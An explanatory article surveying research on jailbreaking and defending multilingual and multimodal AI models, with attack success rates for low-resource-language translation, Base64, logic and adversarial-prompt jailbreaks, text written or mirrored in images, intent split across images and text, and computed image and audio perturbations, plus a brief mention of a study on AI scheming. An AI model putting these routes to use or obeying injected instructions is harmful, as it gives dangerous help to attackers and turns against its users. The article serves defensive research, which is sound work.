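# Defending large AI models across languages, images and sound, and how culture shapes attacks

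## What are multimodal and multilingual models, and what does defending them involve?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers make one by adjusting its parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, until its predictions fit a very large body of existing text. A multilingual model works in several languages, and a multimodal model accepts more than one form of input, or modality (text, images, audio or video). The best-known assistants are now both, and defending them means preventing them from giving dangerous help in response to requests in any language or modality.

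Most people use these systems in languages other than English. OpenAI's assistant, ChatGPT, had 1.2 billion active users in November 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026). Over half of its active users write mainly in a language other than English, most commonly Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026).

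Safety research, by contrast, focuses heavily on English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences of 2020 to 2024 and discarded the 28% that were off topic. In the rest, English appeared almost ten times as often as Chinese, the second most studied language. About half of the English-only papers never named the language they studied. The survey also examined 24 top-ranking models with published system reports. Of these, 20 supported many languages, but the developers of only 5 reported safety training and adversarial testing in more than one. Other developers may have done such work without reporting it.

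### How text, images and sound enter one model

The model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer recalculates every list in the light of the others, so that the list for "bank" comes out differently in a sentence about rivers and in one about loans. The list at a given layer is the token's representation there. From the last layer the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the end of the text and starts again. For an image i and a text prompt t, the probability of an answer made of the tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on is therefore

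P(y | i, t) = P(y₁ | i, t) × P(y₂ | i, t, y₁) × P(y₃ | i, t, y₁, y₂) × …

*Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) gives this formulation, written out here term by term. The model generates a refusal the same way it generates any other answer, and it contains no separate list of forbidden topics. Training has made the opening words of a refusal probable after some inputs and improbable after others, so any change to the input can change those probabilities.

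All languages share one vocabulary and one stack of layers, but not equally. Training text is plentiful for high-resource languages, such as English, Mandarin and Spanish, and scarce for the thousands of low-resource languages, though no agreed threshold separates the two groups. A vocabulary built mainly from English text also tends to cut a Swahili word into more fragments than an English one. A developer's list of supported languages is a poor guide to what a model can do. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that when government AI safety bodies from several countries tested two models in ten languages, one of the models officially listed only English but could work in others.

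Pictures and sounds must be converted before a language model can process them alongside text. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025), which presents an openly published model, describes the usual three parts of a system that does this for pictures. A vision encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers that capture what is in it. A projector, typically a small network, maps those lists into the space the language model uses for text. The language model then receives the converted lists together with the text tokens. For example, an encoder that cuts a picture of 336 by 336 pixels into squares of 14 by 14 produces 24 × 24 = 576 lists, and after projection the language model handles them much as it would 576 extra tokens. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025) explains that audio works the same way, with an encoder that captures how the sound changes over time and across frequencies.

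This pipeline is common among image-reading models that differ in other details, according to *MS-Resampler* (2026). *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes an exception, SOLO, which takes in raw squares of pixels without a separate encoder.

A developer can add a new kind of input to a language model by training only the projector. Iskandar, Selvan and Victoroff (2026), in *Projector Is All You Train*, did this with three-dimensional objects. The results compared well with those of models in which both the projector and the language model had been retrained, and training processed examples about twice as fast. Retraining the language model also caused its existing abilities to drift. Speed and stability are good reasons to build models this way. But a language model that stays fixed has had no safety training on the new input, so any caution it shows there has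 to come from its training on text.

Attackers can also change images in finer steps than text. Text is made of discrete tokens, with nothing between one vocabulary entry and another, while pixel values are close to continuous. Someone with access to the model's parameters can therefore calculate which tiny changes to a picture would shift the output most. A computed change to an image or sound that alters the model's behaviour is called an adversarial perturbation.

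### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model give help that it has learned to refuse. The attacker is the user, and the harm usually falls on someone outside the conversation. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that the model reads while working for someone else, such as a web page, an email or a picture, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. The victim is often that user.

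Jailbreaks and prompt injections call for different defences. To defend against a jailbreak, the defender asks whether anyone should get the help requested. An injected instruction may look innocent, so the defender has to ask who gave it. For example, a filter on harmful topics would not catch "Forward the latest invoice to this address".

The literature often does not separate jailbreaking from prompt injection. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peng, Bi and colleagues, 2024) lists prompt injection as one strategy for jailbreaking. In the ten-language test by Vij and colleagues, the "jailbreaking" category consisted of 251 prompts adapted from a prompt-injection test set, and the testers put the system's instructions and the attack into a single message. Protection in that category was the weakest of the five they measured, especially outside English.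 The category includes attempts to override earlier instructions or extract a password as well as requests for dangerous help, so it is hard to say whether the result mostly reflects prompt injection or jailbreaking. Most other evidence comparing languages concerns jailbreaks or undisguised harmful requests, and much less is known about how prompt injection varies between languages.

### One request by four routes

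Suppose someone wants a workable plan for laundering the proceeds of a fraud, which a model should refuse to give. They can type the request in English or Swahili, send a photograph of the English sentence on a sheet of paper, or speak it.

Developers have trained and tested models most on typed English. Typed Swahili goes through the same layers but as different tokens, and the model was trained on far fewer of them. A photograph of the request on paper gives the model no text tokens of the request. The typed part of the message may only ask the model to do what the paper describes, and the incriminating words are pixels until the vision encoder converts them. An image that carries a request as written words is called a typographic input. Products handle speech in different ways. Some transcribe the recording first and pass on the text, so text defences apply to the transcript, including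 any errors in it. Others feed the sound through an audio encoder and projector, and may never produce a transcript.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) tested the Swahili route on a small scale, using 75 harmful requests and Llama-3.1-8B, a model whose parameters anyone can download. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and 8 in Swahili (10.7%). Across all five non-English languages tested, it gave 35 unsafe answers out of 375, and a gap that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0013). The percentages for individual languages are much less certain. The study relied on machine translation and used another model to label the answers, and for a subset of 25 requests the plausible range for Swahili runs from about 12% to 43%.

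### Where a defence can sit

A defender can act at four points: during training, on the input before the model receives it, inside the model while it processes the input, and on the output before the user sees it.

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, then reward the kinds of answer that human raters prefer. All four versions of the laundering request reach the same trained model, so in principle safety training defends against them all. In practice, the training examples are mostly English text, and the defence works against each version only as far as the model generalises from those examples.

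Checks on the input often use a guard model, a separate model that labels inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. Peng and colleagues also describe defences that transform a prompt before passing it on. These checks are weak against input they cannot process. A text-only guard model cannot process the photograph unless another program extracts the words first, or the recording unless it is transcribed. It can process the Swahili text, but may never have learned to classify it.

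A detector inside the model works on representations, looking for patterns in the numbers at one or more layers that tend to accompany harmful requests. By this stage all four versions have become lists of the same length in the same sequence, so one detector could in theory cover them all. Experiments are needed to show whether the pattern for "someone wants to launder money" looks alike in English, in Swahili and in a photograph.

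Checking a model's output has the advantage that the form of the input matters little, since even a photographed question gets an answer in ordinary text. But a question in Swahili will probably be answered in Swahili, so the check must work in that language too. Results from Vij and colleagues, who used a model as a judge, suggest this is difficult. The judge's labels differed from those of human annotators in 18.9% of Japanese cases and 15.0% of Telugu ones. Its most common mistake was to pass an answer that opened with a warning and then supplied the harmful content.

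### Three measures

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test prompts to which the model gives an unsafe answer. Llama gave 8 unsafe answers out of 75 in Swahili, an ASR of 10.7%. Each study defines "unsafe" differently, so rates from different studies are not directly comparable.

Refusal rate is the share of prompts that the model declines to answer. It and the attack success rate (ASR) need not add up to 100%, because a model can also misunderstand a prompt. Out of 100 harmful prompts, a model might give 10 unsafe answers, refuse 60 and miss the point of the other 30. Vij and colleagues give an example in Telugu, where a model asked about a private individual's family invented a life story in which he became a film star, and mixed in unrelated English text about an American actress. This was neither a refusal nor a real leak. Malik and colleagues found the same problem on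 a larger scale in two image-reading models that had gained their languages late in training, from translated examples. In the languages the models handled less well, both unsafe answers and refusals were rarer. They use the term safety-by-failure for a low ASR that occurs because the model did not understand the request. This apparent safety can disappear as soon as the model's grasp of the language improves.

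A false positive is a harmless input that a defence labels as harmful. Harmless messages vastly outnumber harmful ones, so even a low false positive rate can block many of them. For example, if 100 out of 100,000 messages are harmful, a guard model that catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will block 95 harmful messages and 999 harmless ones. Adding checks increases the number of false positives. Four checks in a row, each with a 1% false positive rate and independent errors, would block 3.9% of harmless messages.

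### Why the number of routes matters

An attacker who fails by one route can try another. If each route lets an attack through with probability p, and n routes fail independently of each other, the chance that at least one of them lets it through is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an attacker has ten routes, each with an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. A defence that looks strong on each route therefore fails against nearly one in five attackers who try all ten. Five languages in two modalities are enough to make ten routes, and an attacker can mix them further, for example by photographing Swahili text.

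Real routes are not independent, because they run through the same model. Malik and colleagues computed image perturbations using prompts in one language and found that the same images still caused failures with prompts in others. These tests measured errors in captions and reasoning, not whether the model stopped refusing harmful requests, but they show that a weakness in the shared part of a model can appear in many languages at once. For ten routes that each let through 2% of attacks, the total would be 2% if the same attacks got through everywhere and 20% if every route failed on different attacks. The true figure lies somewhere between, and the 18% calculated by assuming independence is close to the pessimistic end.

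The assumption that all routes are equally strong, by contrast, understates the risk. If nine routes stay at 2% and the tenth rises to the 10.7% that Gaikwad measured for Swahili, the total, still assuming independence, rises from 18% to about 25%. An attacker who knows which route is weak doesn't need to try the other nine. Averages hide such weak routes. In figures that Yong and colleagues reproduce from earlier work, the open model Vicuna scored 94.0 for harmlessness in English and 69.3 on average over ten languages, but only 18.4 in Bengali.

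## Why does safety training carry over poorly from English to other languages?

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text that includes at least some writing in many languages. Safety training comes later and uses far fewer examples, most of them in English. A model can therefore follow requests in a language for which its developer never supplied an example of refusal. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) calls this mismatched generalisation, meaning that the model has an ability in some domain but its safety training does not extend to that domain.

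The clearest example from Wei and colleagues was Base64, a standard encoding that rewrites data as a string of letters and digits. Large models probably learn it in pretraining. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, leading models in the spring of 2023, could be led to answer harmful requests in Base64 that they refused in plain English, most likely because their safety training contained nothing like it. Wei and colleagues warned that this mismatch between what models can do and what safety training covers might grow in larger models unless developers widen safety training to match. They also described a second weakness, competing objectives, in which a prompt makes a model's training to follow instructions conflict with its training to refuse.

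A simple formula keeps ability and refusal apart. Let u be the share of harmful requests in a given language that the model understands well enough to answer, and r the share of those that it refuses. Then

unsafe answer rate = u × (1 − r)

As a language gets rarer in the training text, the model tends to understand a smaller share of harmful requests (u) and refuse a smaller share of those it understands (r). Mismatched generalisation makes r fall faster than u. If, for example, u is 0.98 and r is 0.95 in English, about 5% of harmful requests get an unsafe answer. In a language where u is 0.7 and r is 0.6, the rate is 28%. Where the model understands only a fifth of requests, the rate cannot exceed 20% even if the model never refuses, an effect called safety-by-failure.

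### GPT-4 in 2023

The best-known demonstration, now dated, is *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023). Yong, Menghini and Bach used Google Translate to translate the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a public test set, into 12 languages. They sent the translations to GPT-4, translated the answers back and labelled them by hand. GPT-4 engaged with fewer than 1% of the requests in English, but it gave an on-topic answer to 79% of the 520 in at least one of four low-resource languages.

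That 79% is the success rate of an attacker who tries all four languages. The individual rates were 53% for Zulu, 43% for Scots Gaelic, 29% for Hmong and 16% for Guarani. None of the eight high- and medium-resource languages exceeded 15% individually, but the 79% should be compared with their combined rates, which were 11% for the four high-resource languages and 22% for the four medium-resource ones. Later summaries tend to mix individual and combined rates. For instance, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) sets the combined 79% beside the single-language 15%. The gap is large either way. Under the pessimistic assumption that the four low-resource languages failed independently of one another, the combined rate would have been 84%, so trying several languages helped the attacker nearly as much as it would have under that assumption.

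Hmong and Guarani look safer than Zulu mainly because GPT-4 understood them less well. About two thirds of its responses in each language were unclear, and often it only named the language or translated the request into English, so u in the formula was low. Of the Hmong requests that it either answered or refused, it answered 86%, so r was even lower.

*All Languages Matter*, also from autumn 2023, tested four widely used models and found that each was less safe in every other language tested than in English. These studies did not establish a cause. Yong, Menghini and Bach wrote that they had shown how the attack works but not why.

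### Too few refusals or too little text?

Mismatched generalisation attributes the problem to safety training, while a rival explanation attributes it to pretraining. A model that has seen little text in a language may represent that language too crudely to learn to refuse in it, however many refusal examples the developer adds to safety training. The two explanations are hard to separate because languages with little text on the web usually have little safety data too.

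Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, ranked languages by their share of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that many developers use for pretraining. Native speakers translated 315 harmful requests into nine languages. ChatGPT's rate of unsafe answers rose from 4.3% in the high-resource languages to 14.9% in the low-resource ones, and GPT-4's rose from 3.6% to 10.2%. Deng and colleagues blamed safety tuning, but the pretraining explanation would predict the same pattern. Bad translation explains little of the increase, since ChatGPT's average rate was nearly the same with machine translations of the requests (11.2%) as with human ones (10.2%).

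To tell the explanations apart, researchers have to change either the safety training or the pretraining and hold the other fixed. If the gap comes from safety training, adding examples of refusals in a language should close it without any new pretraining. If it comes from pretraining, adding those examples should do little, and pretraining on more ordinary text in the language should narrow the gap even when the safety examples stay the same.

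Deng and colleagues fine-tuned ChatGPT on 50 question-and-answer pairs in each of ten languages. Only about 15 pairs per language concerned unsafe requests. The average unsafe rate over the nine non-English languages fell from 10.2% to 4.0%. So few examples could hardly have taught the model a language. It seems more likely that the model already had the language ability but lacked the refusals.

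Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, ran much the same experiment on a weaker model and reached the opposite conclusion. They took Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, before any safety training, and trained it on safety data translated in equal amounts into high- and low-resource languages. Their harmful rate excludes irrelevant answers, so it is close to a direct measure of 1 − r.

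| Version of Llama 2 | Harmful rate, high-resource | Harmful rate, low-resource |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| Fine-tuned on translated examples | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on translated preferences | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% |

Before safety training, the model was about equally unsafe in every language, and the gap appeared only after it. Because the training data were balanced across languages, Shen and colleagues ruled out a shortage of safety examples and traced the problem to pretraining. But equal numbers of examples did not necessarily provide equal amounts of usable instruction. Reinforcement learning relies on a second model to score answers, and in the low-resource languages that model picked the better of two answers 49% of the time, no better than chance. The machine translations may also have been poor.

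They also tested the pretraining explanation directly by repeating the fine-tuning on a version of Llama 2 with extra multilingual pretraining. The explanation predicts that the gap between low-resource and high-resource languages would shrink, but the harmful rate dropped by 2.4 points in both groups and the gap stayed at 13.2 points. Added language training can also weaken a model's existing safeguards. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, a 2025 study by Upadhayay and Behzadan found this effect when a safety-trained model was fine-tuned on a new language using only harmless data.

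The two results can be reconciled if training on a few refusals helps a lot in a model that already knows the language, as ChatGPT largely did, but does little in one that does not. Neither team varied both language knowledge and refusal training in a single model, so this remains a guess. The same kind of evidence is also used to support both explanations. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, cites reductions in harmful output of about 45% in high-resource languages and 20% in low-resource ones, much like those of Meta's chat model, as a sign that safety training favours high-resource languages. *LLM Scheming Inversely Scales with Pretraining Language Coverage* (2026) reports a similar gap in scheming, meaning covert action against a developer's or user's wishes. It lists limited safety training, limited pretraining and flawed translation as possible causes.

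### Evidence from inside the models

Researchers can also check whether a model's representations register a request as harmful even when the model doesn't refuse it. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) did this for three open models in 23 languages in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource languages (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba).

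Aziz and colleagues averaged a model's representations of harmful requests in high-resource languages and subtracted the average for harmless ones to get a direction pointing towards harm. A request's harmfulness score is how far its representation lies along that direction. Harmful and harmless requests scored differently even in Sinhala and Yoruba, which suggests that the models can register harm in those languages. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request outscored a harmless one more than 85% of the time, including in several languages where the model seldom refused. But harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower overall, so fewer of them reached the range associated with refusal. Artificially raising the scores restored many refusals.

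*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), a study of a model built for English and the major Indian languages, found that the direction for detecting harm and the direction for refusing were almost unrelated at every layer. Detecting harm and refusing are therefore separate steps, and a model can do the first and still fail to do the second.

Safety training carries over even less well to the least-resourced languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) found that Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from China, failed to refuse 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. These figures count every answer that is not a refusal, so some may be useless to an attacker. The model's representations of harmful and harmless requests also overlapped heavily in Bashkir and Tajik. Adding the English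 refusal direction lowered the failure rate to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik.

Information about harm may be present despite heavy overlap. Yoruba overlapped nearly as much in Ivanova's test, yet Aziz and colleagues could still separate harmful from harmless requests in it with other models. Mismatched generalisation seems the better explanation for languages that a model handles passably, such as Swahili. Scarce pretraining text probably matters more for languages like Bashkir, where even a strong push towards refusal works only partly.

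### When the request is also a jailbreak

The studies so far mostly used plain translated requests. Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, added jailbreaks. They tested six models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, two sizes of Qwen2.5 and two of Llama 3.1) in ten languages, on AdvBench and on 200 requests from HarmBench, a more varied test set. One jailbreak rewrites the request as an expression in formal logic. The other surrounds the request with a computed string of characters and rules that discourage refusal. GPT-4o judged the answers, and native speakers of nine of the languages checked samples.

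On plain requests, the two commercial models had almost closed the gap. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to fewer than 1% of the AdvBench requests in every language. In Bengali its rate was 0.8%, where GPT-4 had engaged with 13% of the same requests two years earlier, though under different judges. The open models were a different matter, and Llama 3.1-8B reached 52% in Bengali. Averaged over all six models, the HarmBench results come to:

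| Type of request | High-resource (English, Spanish, German, Chinese) | Medium-resource (Arabic, Turkish, Korean) | Low-resource (Bengali, Swahili, Telugu) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8.0% | 16.0% | 27.6% |
| Logic jailbreak | 52.0% | 51.4% | 36.8% |
| Adversarial-prompt jailbreak | 62.0% | 66.3% | 64.5% |

The logic jailbreak reverses the order. English, one of the safest of the ten languages for plain requests, became the least safe, and Telugu became the safest. Atil and colleagues suggest this happens because models are better at interpreting oddly phrased requests in languages they handle well.

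The formula shows how this can happen. A jailbreak lowers r in every language, but a strange format also lowers u in languages the model already understands less well. If r is 0.4 in both languages, the unsafe rate is 57% when u = 0.95 and 30% when u = 0.5. Deng and colleagues had found a similar pattern in 2023. When they translated an English jailbreak text into the language of the request, ChatGPT's average unsafe rate fell from 81% to 59%, and it fell most in low-resource languages.

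The usual account that models are less safe in lower-resource languages holds for plain requests but not in general. Improving a model's Telugu without adding refusals could make it easier to jailbreak in Telugu. In Swahili, a more capable model may be less safe even for plain requests. On HarmBench, the larger Qwen model gave unsafe answers in Swahili more often than the smaller one (39.5% against 17.0%), though less often in English (2.0% against 11.5%). In Telugu, the larger model was safer.

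Atil and colleagues also describe a reversal for the adversarial-prompt jailbreak, based on how languages rank within each model, but the average rates hide two opposite patterns. In the two Qwen models and the smaller Llama, the jailbreak worked about 95% of the time in high-resource languages and 75% in low-resource ones. In GPT-4o, Sonnet 4 and the larger Llama, it worked about 29% of the time in high-resource languages and 54% in low-resource ones. Sonnet 4 usually resisted the jailbreak in English and gave no unsafe answers there, but 44% of its answers were unsafe in Turkish and 47.5% in Swahili. Models seem to learn resistance to jailbreaks mainly in English and carry it over poorly to other languages. When a model has little resistance in any language, how well it understands the language limits how often the jailbreak works.

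Atil and colleagues did not count invalid answers, so a low rate in Telugu may reflect a model's poor grasp of the language more than safe behavior.

They also tried two defences. The first is a prompt that makes the model check its own answer for harm. It cut GPT-4o's unsafe answers to plain HarmBench requests by at least 90% in every language, but raised the smaller Qwen's rate in English from 11.5% to about 27.5%, perhaps because that model follows instructions less well. Languages that were less safe without the check mostly remained less safe with it. The second defence is a small classifier that reads the answer. It was trained only on the smaller Qwen's answers to plain requests, but worked well on jailbroken answers from all six models. Among the other models' answers to plain requests, nearly half of those it flagged as unsafe were safe.

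### Mixed languages, scripts and dialects

Code-switching, the mixing of languages within a conversation or sentence, is common in much of Africa and Asia. A model may handle both languages well but have been trained on few refusals of requests that mix them. A review by Lemofouet and colleagues describes a 2025 study by Song and colleagues in which mixed-language prompts got past GPT-3.5's safeguards up to 67% of the time and GPT-4's up to 40%, depending on how different the languages were and how the prompt combined them. Both models are old, but the review also cites a 2026 synthesis by Banerjee and colleagues, which found that safeguards still weaken sharply on code-mixed text.

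Transliteration, writing a language in the script of another, changes the tokens a model receives but not the words a speaker recognizes. Lemofouet and colleagues give no figure for its effect on safety, though script may partly explain a gap between Tajik and Persian. The two languages are largely mutually intelligible, but Tajik uses the Cyrillic alphabet and Persian uses Arabic script. Ivanova's model refused only 8% of harmful requests in Tajik, while the models tested by Aziz and colleagues refused 79% on average in medium-resource languages, a group that includes Persian. Script can be only part of the difference, because the two studies used different models and judges, and Tajik has far less digital text.

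Most studies overlook dialects. The best evidence concerns Singlish, the everyday English of Singapore, which borrows heavily from Malay and Chinese. In *Safe at the Margins* (2025), Lim, Khoo and colleagues combined ordinary fine-tuning with a method that learns from single answers marked good or bad. Lemofouet and colleagues report that this cut toxic output in Singlish by 99%. The result doesn't show whether the model also gave less help with dangerous requests. But it is what we would expect from mismatched generalisation, because Singlish is so close to English that the model already has most of the ability and mainly lacks safety examples.

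### How much research looks beyond English

Safety research has grown in all languages, but fastest in English. In Yong and colleagues' survey of conference papers, English-only papers outnumbered the rest by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. The imbalance was greatest in work on alignment and jailbreaks. Papers that cover other languages mostly study many at once, which leaves little room to examine any one closely. Afrikaans, for example, appears in only one paper, alongside about 30 other languages. The survey found papers by searching abstracts for "safe" and "safety", so it will have missed some work.

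Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, reviewed 43 studies from 2021 to 2025. The datasets covered 111 languages, most often Chinese, French and Italian. About 90% of the datasets included at least one language from the best-resourced class, and 8% included one with almost no digital presence. Many papers do not say which regional variety of a language they tested, so the reviewers had to count all varieties as one language, and their totals do not show differences between dialects. Only 11 of the 43 studies proposed any remedy.

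The later review by Lemofouet and colleagues selected 50 studies from about 1,500 records and found that African languages have especially few safety tests. It reports that most studies attribute poor transfer to uneven pretraining, but the experiments don't justify so firm a consensus. It also cites Atil and colleagues as showing that low-resource languages remain more vulnerable to jailbreaks, but leaves out the reversal. Few existing datasets could be used to test for that reversal in other languages, since only 30% of those that Krasnodębska and colleagues examined explicitly include adversarial prompts.

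## Why do images and sound weaken safeguards built for text?

A request made through a picture can differ even more from the examples used in safety training than one made in a rare language, because a picture doesn't use the model's vocabulary at all. Feature fusion means combining representations of images or sound with those of text inside one model.

The weakness starts with how developers train the projector, which converts image features into a form the language model can use. They usually freeze the language model, show it pictures, and adjust the projector until the model gives each picture's caption a high probability. This rewards features that let the model describe the picture, but it doesn't require those features to resemble the tokens of a sentence with the same meaning. In *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, Yang, Stice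 and colleagues (2025) found that image tokens in LLaVA-1.5, a widely studied open model, lay more than 30 times as far from text tokens as text tokens lay from one another. Refusals the model learned from text may not extend to image tokens that far away.

Across a handful of open models, those with a larger gap between image and text tokens gave more unsafe answers (a correlation of 0.71). That is weak evidence because the sample is so small, but Yang and colleagues also tested the link by experiment. When they trained LLaVA-1.5's projector with an added penalty on the average squared distance between image and text tokens, the model's rate of unsafe answers fell by up to 16.3%. The added training included no safety examples, and the model did no worse on ordinary tasks. The gap therefore seems to be part of the cause of unsafe answers, at least in models of that generation.

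In those models, even a blank image could weaken safeguards. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that adding one to openly harmful text raised LLaVA-1.5's attack success rate (ASR) by 28%. Newer models mostly lack this weakness, so an image has to contribute something to the attack to work against them. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five newer models, with and without an unrelated harmless photograph. The photograph lowered the ASR in four models and raised it slightly in the fifth, from 8.6% to 10.9%.

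### Three routes past text safeguards

An attacker with access to a model's parameters can compute an adversarial perturbation. If x is the original picture and δ the change, the model receives x + δ, and the usual limit on the change is

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The left side is the largest change to any single colour value. *FusionAudit* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets ε to 8/255, so on the usual scale from 0 to 255 no value may change by more than 8 steps, or about 3%. People barely notice such a change. But a picture of 336 by 336 pixels has 338,688 colour values, and the attacker can choose whether to raise or lower each one.

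The same attack works with sound. *SPIRIT* (2025) tested it on two open speech models, Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni. Neither gave an unsafe answer to ordinary recordings of harmful requests. With computed noise added, the attack success rate rose to 79% and 92%. Random noise had no such effect, so the attack depends on shaping the noise to fit the model. Some perturbations also carry over between languages, which the next section discusses.

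The other two routes need no access to the model's parameters. One is to write the request in an image or speak it aloud. The other is to split the intent between modalities, for example by asking in text how to carry out "this activity" and attaching a picture of someone breaking into a phone. A filter that checks only the text misses the intent, and one that checks only the picture may miss it too.

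Chen and colleagues tried several published attacks of these kinds. The table gives the ASR for each model, with one attempt per request.

| How the request arrives | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma 3-4B | GLM-4.1V-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As text alone | 1.3% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 6.7% | 8.6% |
| As text, with an unrelated photograph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.8% | 10.9% |
| Written in an image | 0% | 1% | 13% | 29% | 73% |
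| Written in an image, mirrored | 81% | 2% | 90% | 96% | 78% |
| Split into parts among other pictures | 28% | 32% | 29% | 60% | 84% |
| Through an invented scene that fits it | 26% | 3% | 24% | 57% | 67% |

GPT-4o never gave an unsafe answer when the text in an image was written plainly, but it usually did when the text was mirrored and the prompt explained how to read it. Its resistance seems to have depended on the attack taking a familiar form. The logic jailbreak in the previous section worked in a similar way.

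Claude resisted every attack except the split request. Some of that resistance may come from outside the model. In a related experiment with noise-filled images, Anthropic's service returned an error or an empty reply to all 313 requests, so the model itself never answered.

Splitting the intent between text and image does not always help the attacker, and it helps most when the text safeguards work. Wei, Li and colleagues paired the same images with either openly harmful text or a harmless rewording, on three older models and two test sets. In five of the six comparisons, the harmless wording led to fewer unsafe answers. LLaVA-1.5's ASR, for example, fell from 84.9% to 67.0% on HADES, a set of 750 harmful requests with matching pictures. In these five comparisons, the models refused so few of the openly harmful requests that hiding the intent gained nothing, and they probably misread some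 of the pictures. In the sixth, InternVL-Chat refused most of the openly harmful requests, and the harmless wording raised its ASR from 31.7% to 67.7%.

### Unrecognised harm or missing refusal?

There are two explanations for what goes wrong inside the model. The first is that the picture keeps the model from recognizing that the request is harmful, in which case the model needs to get better at recognizing harm in pictures. The second is that the model recognizes the harm, but the picture pushes its internal state away from refusal. The remedy would then be to strengthen the link between recognition and refusal.

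The main evidence for the first account comes from requests split between text and a picture, where the model represents harmful and harmless inputs similarly. Wei, Li and colleagues consider this evidence ambiguous because an attacker who splits a request also rewrites the text, so the new wording may explain the result as well as the picture does. Fraud and invasion of privacy are also hard to show in a picture, so a model that misses them may have had too little information to recognize them.

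They therefore studied openly harmful text with a picture attached, and looked at the representation of the last input token, from which the model computes the first word of its answer. In three models, these representations formed three separate groups: harmless requests, refused requests, and harmful requests that the model answered. The widest separation was between harmless and harmful inputs, followed by that between refusals and unsafe answers. Simple classifiers told the groups apart almost perfectly in the middle and later layers. Many of the unsafe answers also contained warnings.

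Each of these observations has a weakness. The harmless examples came from a different dataset, so they differ from the harmful ones in style and subject as well as in harm. The list of phrases that counted as warnings includes "please note that" and "it is important to note", which appear in answers about almost anything. It is also unsurprising that the model detects harm when the text states it. The results still make the second account likely for openly harmful text, much as Aziz and colleagues found for low-resource languages, but they are weaker evidence about split requests.

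### Measuring the shift and removing it

The stronger evidence comes from changing the model's internal state. Wei, Li and colleagues first ran each request with and without its picture. If h(I, T) is the representation at some layer for image I and text T, and h(T) is the representation for the text alone, the picture's total effect is

Δh = h(I, T) − h(T)

Most of that effect is ordinary information about what the picture shows. To isolate the part connected with jailbreaking, they took 50 harmful requests that the model had answered and 50 that it had refused. They averaged the representations of each group and subtracted the refused average from the answered one. Scaled to length 1, the difference is the jailbreak direction d. The jailbreak-related shift is the length of Δh measured along that direction:

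s = Δh · d

Suppose a representation had only two numbers, d were (1, 0), and the picture changed the representation by (3, 4). The change has length 5, and the jailbreak-related shift, the part along d, is 3, so the ratio of shift to change is 3/5 = 0.6. In the real models, this ratio was usually above 0.3 for harmful requests that got through and below 0.1 for harmless ones.

Just before the model produces its first word, a correction called JRS-Rem checks the ratio at each layer. Where the ratio exceeds 0.2, JRS-Rem subtracts s × d from the representation. In the example, it would remove the 3 and keep the 4, which preserves whatever else the picture contributed. The table shows the ASR before and after correction for openly harmful text paired with a generated picture and written keywords. MM-SafetyBench is a second test set, with 1,680 requests.

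| Model | HADES, before | HADES, after | MM-SafetyBench, before | MM-SafetyBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 84.9% | 12.4% | 81.4% | 11.7% |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 71.7% | 2.1% | 73.1% | 5.1% |
| InternVL-Chat-19B | 31.7% | 6.1% | 73.1% | 5.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 14.9% | 2.8% | 20.6% | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 11.1% | 2.0% | 17.4% | 4.3% |
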